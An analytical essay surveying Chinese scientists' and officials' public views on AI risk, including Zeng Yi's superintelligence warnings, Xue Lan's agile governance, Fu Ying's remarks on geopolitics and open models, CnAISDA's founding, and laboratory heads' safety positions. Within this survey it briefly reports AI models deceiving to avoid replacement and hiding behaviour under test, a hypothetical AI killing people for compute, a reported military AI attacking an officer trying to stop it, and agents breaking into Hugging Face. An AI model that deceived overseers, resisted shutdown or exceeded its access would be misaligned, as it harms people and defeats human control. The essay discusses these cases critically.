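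MIRI quotes a similar remark and dates it to March 2024. In that version, Zeng says superintelligence "will" see humans as ants, though he says "many people" believe it will compete with humans for resources and may endanger their survival.

He used ants as an example again in his lecture at Peking University in November 2025. He told the audience that when someone asks a generative model about ants, the answer is generally about how people can use them, as medicine, as animal feed or in jam. Yenching Academy reports that he took this answer as evidence that people habitually divide the world into users and things to be used. He then asked whether people who fear what a superintelligence might do to them had ever thought of protecting ants.

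The argument depends on four premises. The first is that a superintelligence would be so far above people that they could not bargain with it or restrain it. The second is that people treat weaker creatures badly, which is hard to deny. The third is that the system would take human behaviour as a model for its own, or at least as a reason for it. The fourth is that better human behaviour would change what the system does.

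The main objection is that an AI would not necessarily follow the human example, because its goals come from how engineers build and train it. Those goals might have nothing to do with how people treat animals. An AI could destroy humanity even if people had always been kind to ants, and it could protect a cruel humanity if its designers had succeeded in making it value human life.

Zeng's own example supports the objection. In the discussion after his lecture, he imagined an AI that is ordered to complete a huge calculation whatever the consequences, and that eliminates people to get all the computing resources. The AI does this because the order was badly written, not because it learned from human cruelty, and people could have avoided the disaster by writing a better order.

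Zeng gave a partial answer to *People's Daily* in January 2026. He said that online data contain a great deal of bad human behaviour, which a superintelligence will inevitably learn, and that this greatly increases the risk that its goals will diverge from human values and that people will lose control. This explains how human conduct could shape machine conduct, at least for systems that learn from human text. But the same text also contains a great deal of kindness, and people's arguments about why cruelty is wrong. A system can also learn how people behave without adopting their behaviour, and developers train models further after the initial training on raw data.

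Kindness to ants is harder to define than the argument assumes. Conitzer explores this in a philosophical paper of imagined memoirs by humans "aligned" with ants. One stops building a bridge for his colony to spear an anteater, because protecting ants matters more to him than his own safety. Conitzer argues that no version of such a human would be completely satisfactory to the ants. The paper isn't a reply to Zeng, but it suggests that a superintelligence could sincerely try to serve people and still get it badly wrong.

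Human conduct is therefore one influence on how an advanced AI would behave, but calling it the biggest bottleneck overstates its importance. Zeng sometimes makes a more defensible claim. Before the Peking University lecture, he told an interviewer that whether AI becomes a tool, a partner or an adversary depends above all on how people choose to build it today. Human conduct matters enormously if that includes the decisions of engineers and their employers, but how people treat ants has little to do with those decisions.

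### No understanding, but still dangerous

Zeng also tells Chinese readers that today's AI isn't really intelligent. In the article that ran beside the *Wenhui Bao* interview, he described ChatGPT and similar models as "seemingly intelligent information processing" (看似智能的信息处理). A chatbot may ask an unhappy user how it can cheer them up, but Zeng said it has only connected pieces of text. He said it has no concept of "I", so it can't distinguish itself from others, put itself in someone else's place or feel empathy.

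Zeng has two different dangers in mind, so this is consistent with his warnings of extinction. He told the UN Security Council in July 2023 that extinction was a risk in both the short and the long term.

One risk comes from machines that don't understand what they are doing. In the slides for his talk *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, Zeng asks what people should do about machine intelligence that seems intelligent, isn't, and may be very risky. The AI in his computing example could kill people without having feelings or a sense of self, if it had an order, enough power to carry it out, and no grasp of what the person giving the order would have wanted. The risk grows when people hand such systems decisions that the systems cannot take responsibility for, a practice he had criticised in *Wenhui Bao*.

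He also told the audience in November 2025 that he knew of a real military case in which an AI system with orders to eliminate targets at all costs tried to attack an officer who wanted to stop it. The academy's report gives no country, date or source for the incident, so the story adds little to the hypothetical example.

The other danger, for Zeng, comes from a future system that does have a mind. In *People's Daily* he described AGI as an information-processing tool that approaches or reaches human intelligence, and superintelligence as something close to a living being. He first said that superintelligence "will" develop autonomous consciousness (会产生自主意识) and that people would find many of its thoughts and actions hard to understand and even harder to control. Later in the interview he said only that it "may" have self-awareness (可能拥有自我意识).

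The more cautious wording is better. Nobody has shown that a system which outperforms people at everything must be conscious, and Zeng offers no argument for this. His warning doesn't depend on the claim either, since a system without consciousness could have harmful goals and the ability to pursue them.

Consciousness matters more to his proposed remedy. Developers currently train models partly through human feedback, rewarding the answers people prefer. Zeng expects this to fail with superintelligence. He wants such a system to develop moral intuition, empathy and altruism by itself, so that AI moves from complying with ethics to having morality (从合乎伦理变成拥有道德). If empathy requires a self, as he argued in 2023, a machine would need a self before it could care about people.

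He has had this ambition since he was a student, when a professor showed his class Steven Spielberg's film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*. He told TIME that after seeing it, he decided to build "a robot that can love the human species". His research on brain-inspired AI pursues that aim, so he has a professional stake in the remedy as well as expert knowledge of it.

The remedy has a serious weakness, because a system that works out its own morals might reject its designers' rules or reach conclusions that people find appalling. Rejecting those rules would conflict with Zeng's view that safety should be like a gene in the model, which nobody can delete and the model cannot violate. He recognises the possibility of a bad outcome when he asks what would happen if superintelligence turned out "super-evil" (超级邪恶) and not "super-altruistic", but he doesn't explain how engineers would ensure the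 better outcome or test for it.

### From a pause to a slower pace

Some of Zeng's appearances in China were mainly for foreigners. On 5 March 2024, CGTN (2024), the state broadcaster's international channel, published an English-language interview in which he drew the possible futures as a triangle, with AI as a tool at the top, a "quasi-member of society" on the left and an enemy on the right. The same week, the Chinese Academy of Sciences (2024) quoted him in an English-language item on the need for an ethical and safety framework.

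In November 2025, Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge presented a joint statement at an international science conference on researchers' duties in AI development and governance. In the statement, which is available in Chinese, they ask researchers to think long-term and explore several technical paths, regardless of which gives the best results in the short run.

The interview in *People's Daily* on 9 January 2026 was much more clearly aimed at a domestic audience. Peng Fei, one of the paper's commentators, opened by asking about an October 2025 statement that, in his words, called for people to "hold off" (暂缓) developing superintelligence. The original statement, from the Future of Life Institute, was stronger. It called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it.

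Zeng explained why people had signed. He cited research in which leading language models used deception to protect themselves when they faced replacement, and hid bad behaviour when they detected a test. He named failed alignment and loss of control as the central risks. This warning about future AI was more direct than the one he had given *Wenhui Bao*. He had told its readers that models have no "I", and he didn't explain to Peng what it means for such a model to protect itself. But the findings describe behaviour, so they can be true whether or not the model has a self.

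His request was milder than in 2023. He closed by saying it would be better to "slow the pace slightly" (稍稍放慢节奏) and lay a solid foundation for safety than to rush and lead humanity into irreversible danger. He also wanted an international body with the power to get things done, and he praised China's official policy of coordinating development and security. He didn't ask for a moratorium or say whether he supported the October statement.

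China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), a set of English excerpts published a month later, made the call to slow down plainer with the subtitle "Better slow than sorry". The Chinese headline was a question about why the world was paying attention to superintelligence, and the advice to slow down came only in the last sentence. But the English version gave less of the evidence, because it left out the research on deception and the passage about bad human behaviour in the data.

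Zeng's public position in China has therefore moved from supporting a specific pause to generally preferring slower development. That doesn't show that he regrets signing the letter. Developers passed the GPT-4 threshold long ago, so he could hardly repeat the 2023 request in its original form, and it is difficult to demand that Chinese laboratories stop work in an interview with the Party's main newspaper. Peng didn't ask him whether he still stood by the letter.

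## Xue Lan and Fu Ying on governance that lags behind the technology

Xue Lan, a policy scholar, wants governments to act faster, arguing that lawmaking takes too long for a technology that changes every few months. Fu Ying, a former diplomat, argues that the rivalry between the United States and China makes AI more dangerous. Both talk more about institutions than about the technology itself, and both had a part in CnAISDA, China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes.

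### Why the rules fall behind

Xue explained to a domestic audience why governance tends to lag behind technology in an interview with *People's Daily* at the end of July 2026, which Pekingnology (2026) translated. Lawmaking takes time, he said, because it has to be rigorous and cautious. Societies once had decades or even a century to absorb a new technology, but now one can arrive "like a tsunami". Past experience is also a poor guide to new problems. He said people worry that governance may never catch up.

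He had gone into more detail a month earlier in Dalian, speaking English with the podcast host Kuo for a mostly foreign audience. In *Agile Governance*, he said that regulators normally review all the evidence, try to close every gap, and consult experts and the people affected before publishing a rule, and that by then the technology has changed. Xue thinks this delay is a worse problem for AI than for biotechnology, because new frontier models appear so often and AI affects nearly every part of life.

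Few people in Beijing would find this controversial. Wang Jiangping, a former vice minister of industry and information technology, said much the same in an interview with *China Youth Daily*, excerpted in March in China Daily's *Agility key to effective artificial intelligence governance* (2026). On 24 July the overseas edition of *People's Daily* ran a headline on the question of how governance could keep up when technology challenges ethics.

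Xue also thinks slow institutions explain why AI has disappointed many of the companies that invested in it. His main example, in the summer 2026 Tsinghua speech that Pekingnology translated, was the car. For a decade or two after Karl Benz built his prototype, cars were toys for the rich. They became part of ordinary life between about 1910 and 1945, along with proper roads, petrol stations, insurance, driving licences and traffic laws. Today's large models, he said, may be comparable to early engines. Reports claimed years ago that AI could read medical images more accurately than doctors, but it is still hard to say who is responsible for a mistake. Californian officials told him that self-driving lorries were technically ready for the motorway, but that they expected the drivers' unions to delay them.

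In this speech, Xue's complaint is that slow institutions keep people from getting the benefits of AI, whereas in *People's Daily* it was that slow rules leave people exposed to danger. An official who acted on the speech might build data centres and settle liability law without doing anything about loss of control. Xue presumably believes both, but the argument about benefits is much easier to make to a government that calls development its first priority.

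### Rules that change with the evidence

Xue's remedy is "agile governance" (敏捷治理, *minjie zhili*). Regulators should accept that their first rules will be incomplete, issue them quickly and revise them later. He told Kuo that they should also stop treating companies as the enemy in a game of cat and mouse. Kuo's outline of the conversation adds a third element, light-touch tools. Yao Xu of Fudan University argued similarly in Southern People Weekly's *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* (2026), which used the phrase "moving fast in small steps".

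On 23 March 2026, Xue spoke at the China Development Forum in Beijing, which a State Council research centre runs for senior officials, foreign executives and scholars. According to the Chinese summary by the China Development Research Foundation, he discussed AI agents such as OpenClaw. Researchers had found security problems in 36.8 per cent of the 3,984 OpenClaw "skills", or add-ons, they examined. Xue also said that agents make errors in reasoning, perception, memory and carrying out tasks, and will put more jobs at risk.

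He wanted regulators to move from "content safety" to "behaviour safety" (从内容安全向行为安全). That would be a real change, since China's 2023 rules on generative AI were mainly about politically sensitive output, as Singer and colleagues explain. Engineers would limit an agent's permissions and monitor it throughout, so that people could check, interrupt and later trace its actions. The law would divide responsibility between users and platforms, and supervision would depend on the level of risk. For workers, he proposed retraining and a stronger safety net.

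Agile governance suits frequent, reversible harms. If a faulty add-on leaks passwords, the platform can remove it and the regulator can write a better rule. This approach is much less suited to loss of control, because the first clear evidence could be an event that nobody can undo. On the same panel, Christopher Pissarides, a Nobel laureate in economics, warned that late governance can easily cause irreversible harm. He suggested that high-risk applications go through stress tests in a controlled setting and need a regulator's approval before release. Xue could add such a rule without giving up the rest of his scheme, though the scheme would no longer be light-touch.

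The partnership with companies has a similar weakness, because regulators need information that only developers have, and developers have an interest in playing down bad news. Xue told *People's Daily* that society can't let itself be pushed along by the developers of large models with no say in where it is going, and that the wealth from AI shouldn't go only to them. A regulator that acts on this view will sometimes have to overrule the companies it works with.

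### The risk he finds most worrying

In *People's Daily*, Xue named three kinds of risk: malicious use and misuse, loss of control, and "systemic" effects on society. He called loss of control the most concerning and said that both misuse and loss of control had already begun to appear. He gave no example, so readers couldn't tell whether he meant agents that had escaped a test or something less serious.

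Xue wants humanity to keep ultimate control of AI, but he also described AI as a partner and said that people are not its masters. His interviewer, Yang Qiaochu, pointed out that a partnership would mean recognising AI as an agent in its own right. Xue conceded that people would probably argue about this.

He then brought up a pause himself, saying that more and more people in the industry were asking whether it was time for one. When Yang asked whether a pause could work, Xue didn't answer directly. He described recursive self-improvement with no engineers involved, said nobody could know how capable such a model might become, and warned that people must avoid reaching that stage. Xue was blunter about the danger than Zeng but asked for less. Zeng had asked the same newspaper's readers in January for a slightly slower pace.

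Xue's concern predates this interview. He wrote a paper on extreme AI risks with Andrew Yao, Zhang Yaqin and others, which *Science* published on 20 May 2024. A week later, Tsinghua's School of Public Policy and Management published a full Chinese translation in *我院薛澜教授加入25位专家学者联名在Science杂志发表重磅文章* (2024). The paper warns of an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous systems, so the strong version of the warning has been available in Chinese for two years, though on a faculty web page with far fewer readers than *People's Daily*. In April 2026, Xue also spoke at a Capitol Hill meeting on existential risk, which Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance describes in *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026).

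### Fu and Bengio in Paris

Fu made her argument in February 2025 at a side event that the Tony Blair Institute hosted for the Paris AI Action Summit. The event was probably on 9 February, the date in the South China Morning Post, though her centre's English note gives the 10th.

*傅莹在巴黎AI行动峰会期间谈AI安全与治理* (2025), posted by Tsinghua CISS on 15 February, is the Chinese account of Fu Ying's remarks during the Paris AI Action Summit. Fu said people in China worry about AI at two levels: the risks of using it now, and the risks of where the technology is going, including AGI. She called geopolitical interference a third level. To explain, she recalled a 2019 round table in Beijing with Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. She had told them that humanity should be able to control the machines if China and the United States worked together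 with other countries, but that the machines would be more likely to win if countries tried to use highly intelligent machines against each other.

Rivalry could raise the risk in two ways. Scientists lose the chance to work together on safety when, as Fu put it, major countries try to close the platforms for cooperation. Governments also gain a reason to build powerful systems to use against each other. Fu mentioned this second way only in the Kissinger story.

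She blamed Washington, whose technology restrictions she said had "poisoned" (毒化) the atmosphere, and she mentioned nothing that Beijing had done. She thought the best way forward was to combine America's lead in research with China's lead in practical applications, which would probably require Washington to relax those restrictions. American policymakers might refuse because, as Singer and colleagues note, they fear that technical cooperation could inadvertently improve capabilities with military uses. Still, someone who blames Beijing for the rivalry could accept the basic point.

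Fu was also close to the official line. Less than three weeks earlier, Executive Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang had told the World Economic Forum in Davos that unchecked competition over AI was a "gray rhino", a likely danger that people neglect. *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter by the Beijing-based safety organisation Concordia AI, reported his remarks.

The best-known part of the event was Fu Ying's exchange with Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who led the International AI Safety Report. The BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel* reports that she thanked him for the "very, very long" document, which ran to about 400 pages in Chinese, and said she hadn't finished it. She then defended open-source models because they give people "better opportunities to detect and solve problems", and said that the big companies' secrecy made people nervous.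 Bengio replied that criminals could misuse open models, but conceded that safety problems were easier to spot in the Chinese assistant DeepSeek than in ChatGPT.

Silicon UK (2025) reported Fu as saying that open models can be easier to regulate. That is more than she claims in the BBC's quotations or in her own texts, where she says that open models make flaws easier to find and fix. Outsiders can test an open model without asking its developer for access. But the developer can't recall it after release, and users can strip out its safeguards, whereas a company can fix a closed model for everyone at once. Finding problems may matter more than containing them when a model is weak, but Bengio's worry is the more serious one when a model could help someone make a pathogen. Fu's case therefore gets weaker as open models become more capable.

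Her centre's Chinese account called the discussion serious but humorous, and said that Bengio's report had attracted attention in China. It left out the joke about the length and a remark the BBC quoted, that the Chinese "move faster" than the West "but it's full of problems". It said only that risks and challenges exist.

### How CnAISDA came about

Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes in November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park that China also attended. Some Chinese experts then wanted a counterpart. Singer and colleagues trace the first public sign of this interest to a Beijing conference in June 2024, where several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea. That month Zeng Yi announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network". Groups in Beijing and Shanghai set up institutes and websites, apparently competing to become the national body. In September, at the United Nations,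 Zeng showed a slide with the name "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", but months then passed without an official announcement.

Xue's governance institute and Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute hosted the launch in February 2025 at another side event in Paris. Xue presented the new body, and Yao gave a keynote on the growth of technical safety teams in China, according to Concordia AI. Fu told the other Paris audience about it and wrote about it in the *South China Morning Post*, though the association's website didn't list her. Some accounts date the founding to June 2025. They may have taken the date from the study by Singer and colleagues, which came out on 16 June but puts the launch in February.

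The founding members were already well established:

- Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.
- The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute.
- Two research bodies with links to the industry ministry, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID).

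Unlike the others, CCID works mainly on industrial policy and had little to do with AI safety. Singer and colleagues suggest it may provide administrative support or represent the "development" side.

Fu said in Paris that China had chosen a network over a single institute so that everyone could take part. A network also meant that the government didn't have to choose between the competing groups, but it left CnAISDA with few resources. In mid-2025 CnAISDA seemed to have no budget or staff of its own, and its telephone number and address were Tsinghua's. Britain's institute had started with £50 million a year and employed more than 100 people. Some CnAISDA members do test models on their own.

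The association's relation to the government is unclear. Fu said it was established "with government support" (在政府支持下), and Singer and colleagues find the claim credible but couldn't establish which ministry gave the support. When Concordia AI wrote about the launch, no government representative had publicly endorsed the association. This arrangement suits both sides, since the members can speak for China at foreign meetings without committing the government to anything.

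The association presents itself differently in English and Chinese. "Safety" comes before "development" in its English name and after it in the Chinese one (中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络). As of June 2025, its website was only in English. The English version of the document it presented in Paris calls for "early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks, while the Chinese version calls for early warning (预警) without mentioning thresholds. Both versions call for a global ability to stop dangerous models from spreading, which is in some tension with Fu's defence of open source.

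Concordia AI found extensive coverage of the launch in Chinese state media. For foreign readers, CGTN (2025) and the Hong Kong edition of China Daily (2025) reported Fu's remarks on geopolitical interference in English, in nearly identical words. Yet four months after the launch, Singer and colleagues wrote that little had been publicly reported about what the association was.

### Advisers who speak in public

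Xue advises the State Council, and his Schwarzman College biography also lists him as a non-resident senior fellow at the Brookings Institution. If he says in *People's Daily* that loss of control is the most worrying risk, officials may take notice. He would probably lose that influence if he attacked them in public.

He didn't attack them in the July interview. He praised President Xi's "vision and foresight" and said that the Party had been ahead of the society of its time. He also said that no other country was as proactive as China, which quickly introduces laws when a problem emerges. But he thinks that making laws after a problem has emerged is inadequate for AI. He describes governance as lagging in general, and never said that any particular Chinese rule was late.

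The case for reading Xue as independent is that he brought up which risk was worst and whether the industry should pause, though Yang had asked about neither. He had also put his name to the same fear, loss of control, in *Science* two years earlier. Singer and colleagues, who interviewed dozens of people for their study, concluded that the experts behind CnAISDA appear to be genuinely concerned about catastrophic risks, and that the government probably supported it mainly to take part in international discussions. Xue's warnings are therefore good evidence of what he thinks. His praise of China's record is weak evidence, because many of Yang's questions already contained the praise and invited him to agree.

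It is harder to tell how independent Fu's views are. In 2019, four years before Beijing published its Global AI Governance Initiative, she led the drafting of AI principles that included the idea that AI should be safe and controllable, so she didn't simply pick up the subject when it became official policy. But in Paris she also made arguments that served Beijing, blaming Washington for failed cooperation and defending the open-source strategy that most Chinese AI companies prefer. The best sign of her independence is her remark that Chinese AI is "full of problems," which she made in English to a foreign audience.

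## Laboratory heads and company scientists who warn while they build AI

Unlike Xue Lan and Fu Ying, several people who publicly warn about AI also run, finance or advise the organisations that develop it. Some of them decide what their organisations research and release, so readers can compare their words with their work. They also have money or standing at stake, which can lead them to play down the risks if their company sells AI, or to emphasise them if it sells protection from AI.

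### Huang Tiejun's spear and shield

Huang Tiejun of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) signed the 2023 pause letter but has since argued against slowing AI down. In mid-2025, an interviewer asked him whether advancing AI and making it safe were contradictory aims. The Chinese word for contradiction, *maodun* (矛盾), literally means "spear-shield". According to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, Huang replied that people should build stronger shields rather than blunt a spear for fear that it is too sharp.

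He didn't take back his support for the pause. In the same interview, he claimed that OpenAI had not yet released GPT-5 because of the letter. That is implausible, because OpenAI had launched several major models since the letter, including o1, its first reasoning model. The essay cites signs that OpenAI held back the name "GPT-5" because it feared that a modest update would disappoint people.

The two positions are compatible if a pause gives people time to build defenses, which is roughly what the letter proposed. But developers would have to stop making AI more powerful for those six months, and Huang's later advice gives them no reason to stop.

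Huang's forecast may explain why he isn't in more of a hurry. Since at least 2015, he has expected AGI around 2045. In 2024 he said that within 20 years AI would perceive the world as humans do, do anything humans can do, and work orders of magnitude faster, and asked "what will be left for us to do?" (还要我们干什么). If AGI is two decades away, people have time to develop defences, and a six-month pause matters little. Those defences may not be ready if AGI is coming as fast as Andrew Yao believes. Huang's date deserves some scepticism. In 2015 he expected AGI to run on analogue hardware, yet he kept roughly the same date after large language models had transformed the field.

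The shield metaphor also suits some dangers better than others. A bank can use AI to defend itself against criminals who attack it with AI. But if people lose control of an AI system they rely on, that system is itself the threat, and a better shield would have to include ways of understanding and restraining it. In a 2021 paper on AGI, Huang, Gao Wen and others traced this danger to models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and "uncontrollability of consciousness". They proposed better understanding of AI systems, work on alignment and control, and technical standards.

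The details are much weaker and would give engineers little help in building safeguards. The paper calls evolutionary algorithms, which improve a program by repeated variation and selection, a "feasible route" to giving AGI human values. But in the next paragraph it says that this would be extremely difficult, and that only a simulation of the whole human brain would work.

Huang also distinguishes dangers that alarm everyone at once, like the first atomic bomb, from those that build up without an obvious moment of alarm, like pollution from chemical fertilisers. He puts the flood of poor AI-generated text in the second group. He has called for spending as much on the risks of AI as on its development, though he doubts that people will. He is hopeful about the distant future, and imagines AGI expanding civilisation into space while humans watch over the Earth.

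### Zhou Bowen's 45-degree rule

Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, has proposed an "AI-45° Law", which holds that safety and capability should rise equally. On a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis, a developer that follows the rule moves along a 45-degree line. The "law" is a norm, since Zhou often complains that safety work lags behind. The essay suggests that he may have taken the idea from METR, which had published a similar graph shortly before.

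The following scores are invented for illustration. A laboratory starts with a model that scores 20 for both capability and safety, then trains a successor.

| | Capability | Safety | Angle of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 20 | 20 | – |
| Successor that follows the rule | 50 | 50 | 45° |
| Successor with lagging safety | 50 | 30 | about 18° |

In the last row, capability has risen by 30 points and safety by only 10. The laboratory can return to the 45-degree line by adding 20 points of safety, which corresponds to Huang's stronger shield. It could also have held the successor's capability at 30 until safety improved further. Unlike Huang's spear-and-shield metaphor, the rule therefore gives a reason to slow down whenever safety research stalls.

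The angle is hard to measure because it depends on the units used, and nobody has a common unit for safety and capability. If the laboratory counted every safety gain as twice as many points, the lagging successor would move from 18 to about 34 degrees without becoming any safer. Equal progress also preserves any initial gap between safety and capability, so a developer that starts with a dangerous model could follow the rule and still have a dangerous one.

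The paper that introduced the rule also sorts safety methods into three layers, the "Causal Ladder of Trustworthy AGI". The lowest layer, "approximate alignment", covers training a model on examples of good behaviour. The "intervenable" layer covers methods that let people step in and correct the system more precisely. In the "reflectable" layer, the system examines its own actions and keeps refining its understanding of human values. Some entries are research goals that nobody has reached, such as reading a large model's reasoning from its internal workings. The ladder is a useful list of subjects to study, but it doesn't explain how to make AGI safe.

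Zhou has more recently called for a move from "making AI safe" to "making safe AI", with safety designed in from the start. His main example is a model called SafeWork-R1. Its developers first trained it on written-out chains of reasoning and then rewarded it for answers that could be checked automatically. The essay finds no obvious fundamental difference from how other developers train their leading models, so the example falls short of the change Zhou calls for.

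### What Zhang Bo meant in 2022

Zhang Bo, the Tsinghua veteran, said at the Wuzhen internet conference in 2022 that people had expected to lose control of robots only once machines were about as intelligent as humans, but had lost it while machine intelligence was still "so rudimentary". Out of context, this sounds as if computers were already acting on their own.

Zhang used "lost control" to describe the weaknesses of neural networks, which belong to the second of his three generations of AI. The first generation followed hand-written rules, which were rigid and could do little. The second learns from data and is much more capable, but people can't fully explain it, steer it or rely on it in unfamiliar conditions. The third, which researchers have yet to build, should combine knowledge with data and solve these problems. Engineers could still switch second-generation systems off, so Zhang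 was not describing *shikong* in the full sense.

The remark is still relevant to the larger danger, because developers who can't reliably steer a crude system have little reason to expect that a clever one will be easier to steer. Zhang also sees a deeper conflict. He has said that machines can't become intelligent if they completely obey humans, and that people must give them some freedom and initiative. But he also says that people will lose control of machines that surpass them and that such machines should be restricted and regulated, and he hasn't explained how much freedom would be too much.

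In 2022 his practical concerns were algorithmic bias and deepfake fraud, and he dismissed the risk that people would use AI to create weapons. Four years later, Tencent, Huawei and Alibaba helped draft a safety report for the same conference. The report warned that AI was getting better at designing pathogens.

### Zhang Hongjiang on money for testing

By the autumn of 2026, industry figures could cite real incidents in their warnings. Zhang Hongjiang (张宏江) founded BAAI in 2018, after senior posts at Microsoft and the software company Kingsoft, and is now a partner at the venture capital firm Source Code Capital. *Far Greater Priority Should be Given to AI Security, Insider Says* (2026), published by Yicai Global on 29 September, reports that he wants developers to put more energy and resources into testing models for reliability and security "rather than expanding the boundaries of model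 capabilities". Huang, by contrast, would let capabilities advance first and then try to catch up on security.

He cited OpenAI's agents, which had broken into Hugging Face in July. The harm worried him less than the fact that nobody had designed the model to be malicious. He said it could plan its own behaviour "without realizing the risks involved".

Zhang compared AI with nuclear power, where he said most research money now goes to safety to prevent another Chernobyl. The comparison helps explain the scale of what he wants, but engineers already knew how to build working reactors when Chernobyl exploded, whereas AI developers are still competing over basic capability. Yicai's article gives no figure for what AI developers spend on safety, so readers can't tell how large the shortfall is, though someone could at least check Zhang Yaqin's figure of 10 per cent.

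Zhang Hongjiang admitted that AI would be harder to supervise than nuclear weapons. Satellites and seismic instruments can detect nuclear facilities and tests, whereas AI models are software, and companies worldwide develop them for profit. He therefore thinks self-restraint won't work and wants supervision across borders. That would also be difficult for the reason he gives, that models are software. Inspectors could find the huge data centres where developers train the largest models, but they would have more trouble finding copies of the finished models.

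He accepted that if one country pauses, another may catch up, but said that "national interests must yield in the face of risks to humanity's future survival". Few of the speakers discussed so far have been so blunt. He gave the interview at a forum in Singapore, and Yicai published this version in English, so his audience extended beyond the mainland.

### Yao Shunyu on biology and open models

Yao Shunyu (姚顺雨), chief AI scientist at Tencent, gave a more specific warning in Hong Kong in November. He is 28 and worked at OpenAI before joining Tencent, according to World Journal's *粵書記調研騰訊 掌AI的28歲天才姚順雨亮相 同框馬化騰*. He graduated from Tsinghua's Yao Class, but there is no reason to assume he is related to Andrew Yao. The South China Morning Post has also reported the views of a different Yao Shunyu, a scientist at Google.

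Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, quote Yao as saying that models' hacking ability, and soon their ability in biology, "will reach a threshold where it's actually possible to do harm". He was probably speaking at a science summit that the Hong Kong Academy of Sciences co-hosted on 6 and 7 November. OhmyNews reports that he spoke there on the afternoon of the 7th, in a session that Zhang Yaqin chaired.

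BigGo Finance's *Tencent AI Chief* (2026) gives a fuller account, though the site is a news aggregator. It reports that Yao expected AI to speed up drug discovery but also to raise the risk of bioweapons and new pandemics. He said that all Chinese companies and open-source developers had to take these problems seriously, and that Chinese models were not far behind American ones. He also thought that AI's abilities in biology might be harder to manage than its hacking abilities. According to the business site Inc. Russia, this is because attack and defence are harder to separate in biology. Knowing how a virus enters human cells, for example, could help someone make either a vaccine or a weapon.

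Tencent had released its open model, Hy4, a few days earlier. Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026) reports that the company had filtered out training data on subjects such as exploit development and penetration testing. On biology, Tencent said that Hy4 was far below high-risk thresholds because it couldn't turn basic knowledge into usable laboratory protocols.

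This reassurance may not last long, because Yao also plans an "autonomous science lab" that would run complex experiments from start to finish. The lab would need much the same skill that Hy4 lacks. According to OhmyNews, he described AI for science in his talk as moving from specialised models to agents that use tools, and then to agents that build their own tools. Tencent could perhaps keep its most capable scientific models inside the company, but it would then have to change its usual practice of publishing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

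Yao defends open models, arguing that they can strengthen defences. Inc. Russia reports that he prefers a mix of open and closed models. It also reports that Hugging Face had recently used a Chinese open model to repel a cyberattack, after closed American models refused to help because of their built-in safety restrictions. This is a good example of how open models can help defenders, but it comes from cybersecurity, where a defender can sometimes respond within hours. It is much less relevant to pathogens, because developing and distributing a vaccine would take far longer. Yao's case for openness is therefore weakest for pathogens, which he considers harder to manage than cyberattacks.

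BigGo Finance contrasts Yao's view with that of American companies such as Anthropic, which it says want the most advanced models kept strictly closed. The disagreement is narrower than this suggests, because Anthropic's chief executive wrote in July, in *Our position on open-weights models* (Amodei, 2026), that the company had never called for a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities were "a public good". The difficult case is an open model with dangerous capabilities, and neither BigGo Finance nor Ding and Anderson quote Yao on whether Tencent would publish one. Still, he takes the danger more seriously than the *China Daily* column *Closed-model protection call due to anxiety of competition* (2026), whose headline attributes the demand for closed models to fear of competition.

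### Research, releases and interests

The essay on Chinese scientists calls Zhou's Shanghai AI Laboratory one of the most active organisations in China for AI safety research and credits it with much of the country's best work on testing models for dangerous capabilities. Some of this work bears directly on Yao's concern. Xu Jia, a researcher at the laboratory, appeared on a Tsinghua CISS programme about AI and biology, where the discussion covered how to measure how much a model actually helps its users. Testers often check only whether a model refuses a dangerous request, which shows little about what a determined user could get out of it.

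Zhou's work is thus fairly consistent with his warnings, though some research under his "SafeWork" label addresses other problems, such as invented facts in AI output, the checking of AI-written code, and more efficient use of computing power. This research is useful, but a laboratory could succeed at all of it and still be unable to stop a system that resists its operators.

Huang's academy, BAAI, does worse in this comparison. According to the essay, it has not been a major producer of safety research, and his call for stronger shields does not seem to match how it spends its resources. This is one writer's judgement, given without a count of papers or budgets. Huang may also have less control over spending as chairman than he had as president. But he wants as much money for the risks as for development, and he heads an organisation that could set an example, so it is fair to ask more of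 him. It is fair to ask the same of Zhang Hongjiang, BAAI's founder.

Company scientists can warn about AI more easily than they can control their models, and their warnings offer little protection once the models are public. Chen Deli, a senior researcher at DeepSeek, told the Wuzhen conference in November 2025 that he was pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity, according to Reuters' *Future Bright for AI, Dark for Humanity* (2025). In October 2026, the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries. The attacks don't mean that Chen was insincere.

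Tencent has at least changed its product by filtering Hy4's training data, which makes the model less useful to attackers. It has also promised to publish its safety evaluations along with the weights. Li Xiaojian, who founded the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that such filtering was a good compromise between cost and effect, but no existing method could remove the risk completely. Alibaba has gone further and withheld the weights of its latest flagship model.

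Tencent also has commercial reasons for both its caution and its openness. In October, China's commerce ministry proposed an export ban on AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks, so a model with weaker hacking skills should be easier to offer abroad. As for openness, Yao told Zhang Yaqin at the Hong Kong summit that an AI company's lasting advantage lies more in its products than in its models. He said an assistant inside WeChat would have information about a user's friends and schedule that a smarter rival would lack. ITHome's *腾讯姚顺雨谈“AI 模型公司护城河”* (2026), a report on that conversation, covers only this commercial argument. If Yao is right, Tencent gives up far less by publishing a model than would a company that depends on selling access to its models.

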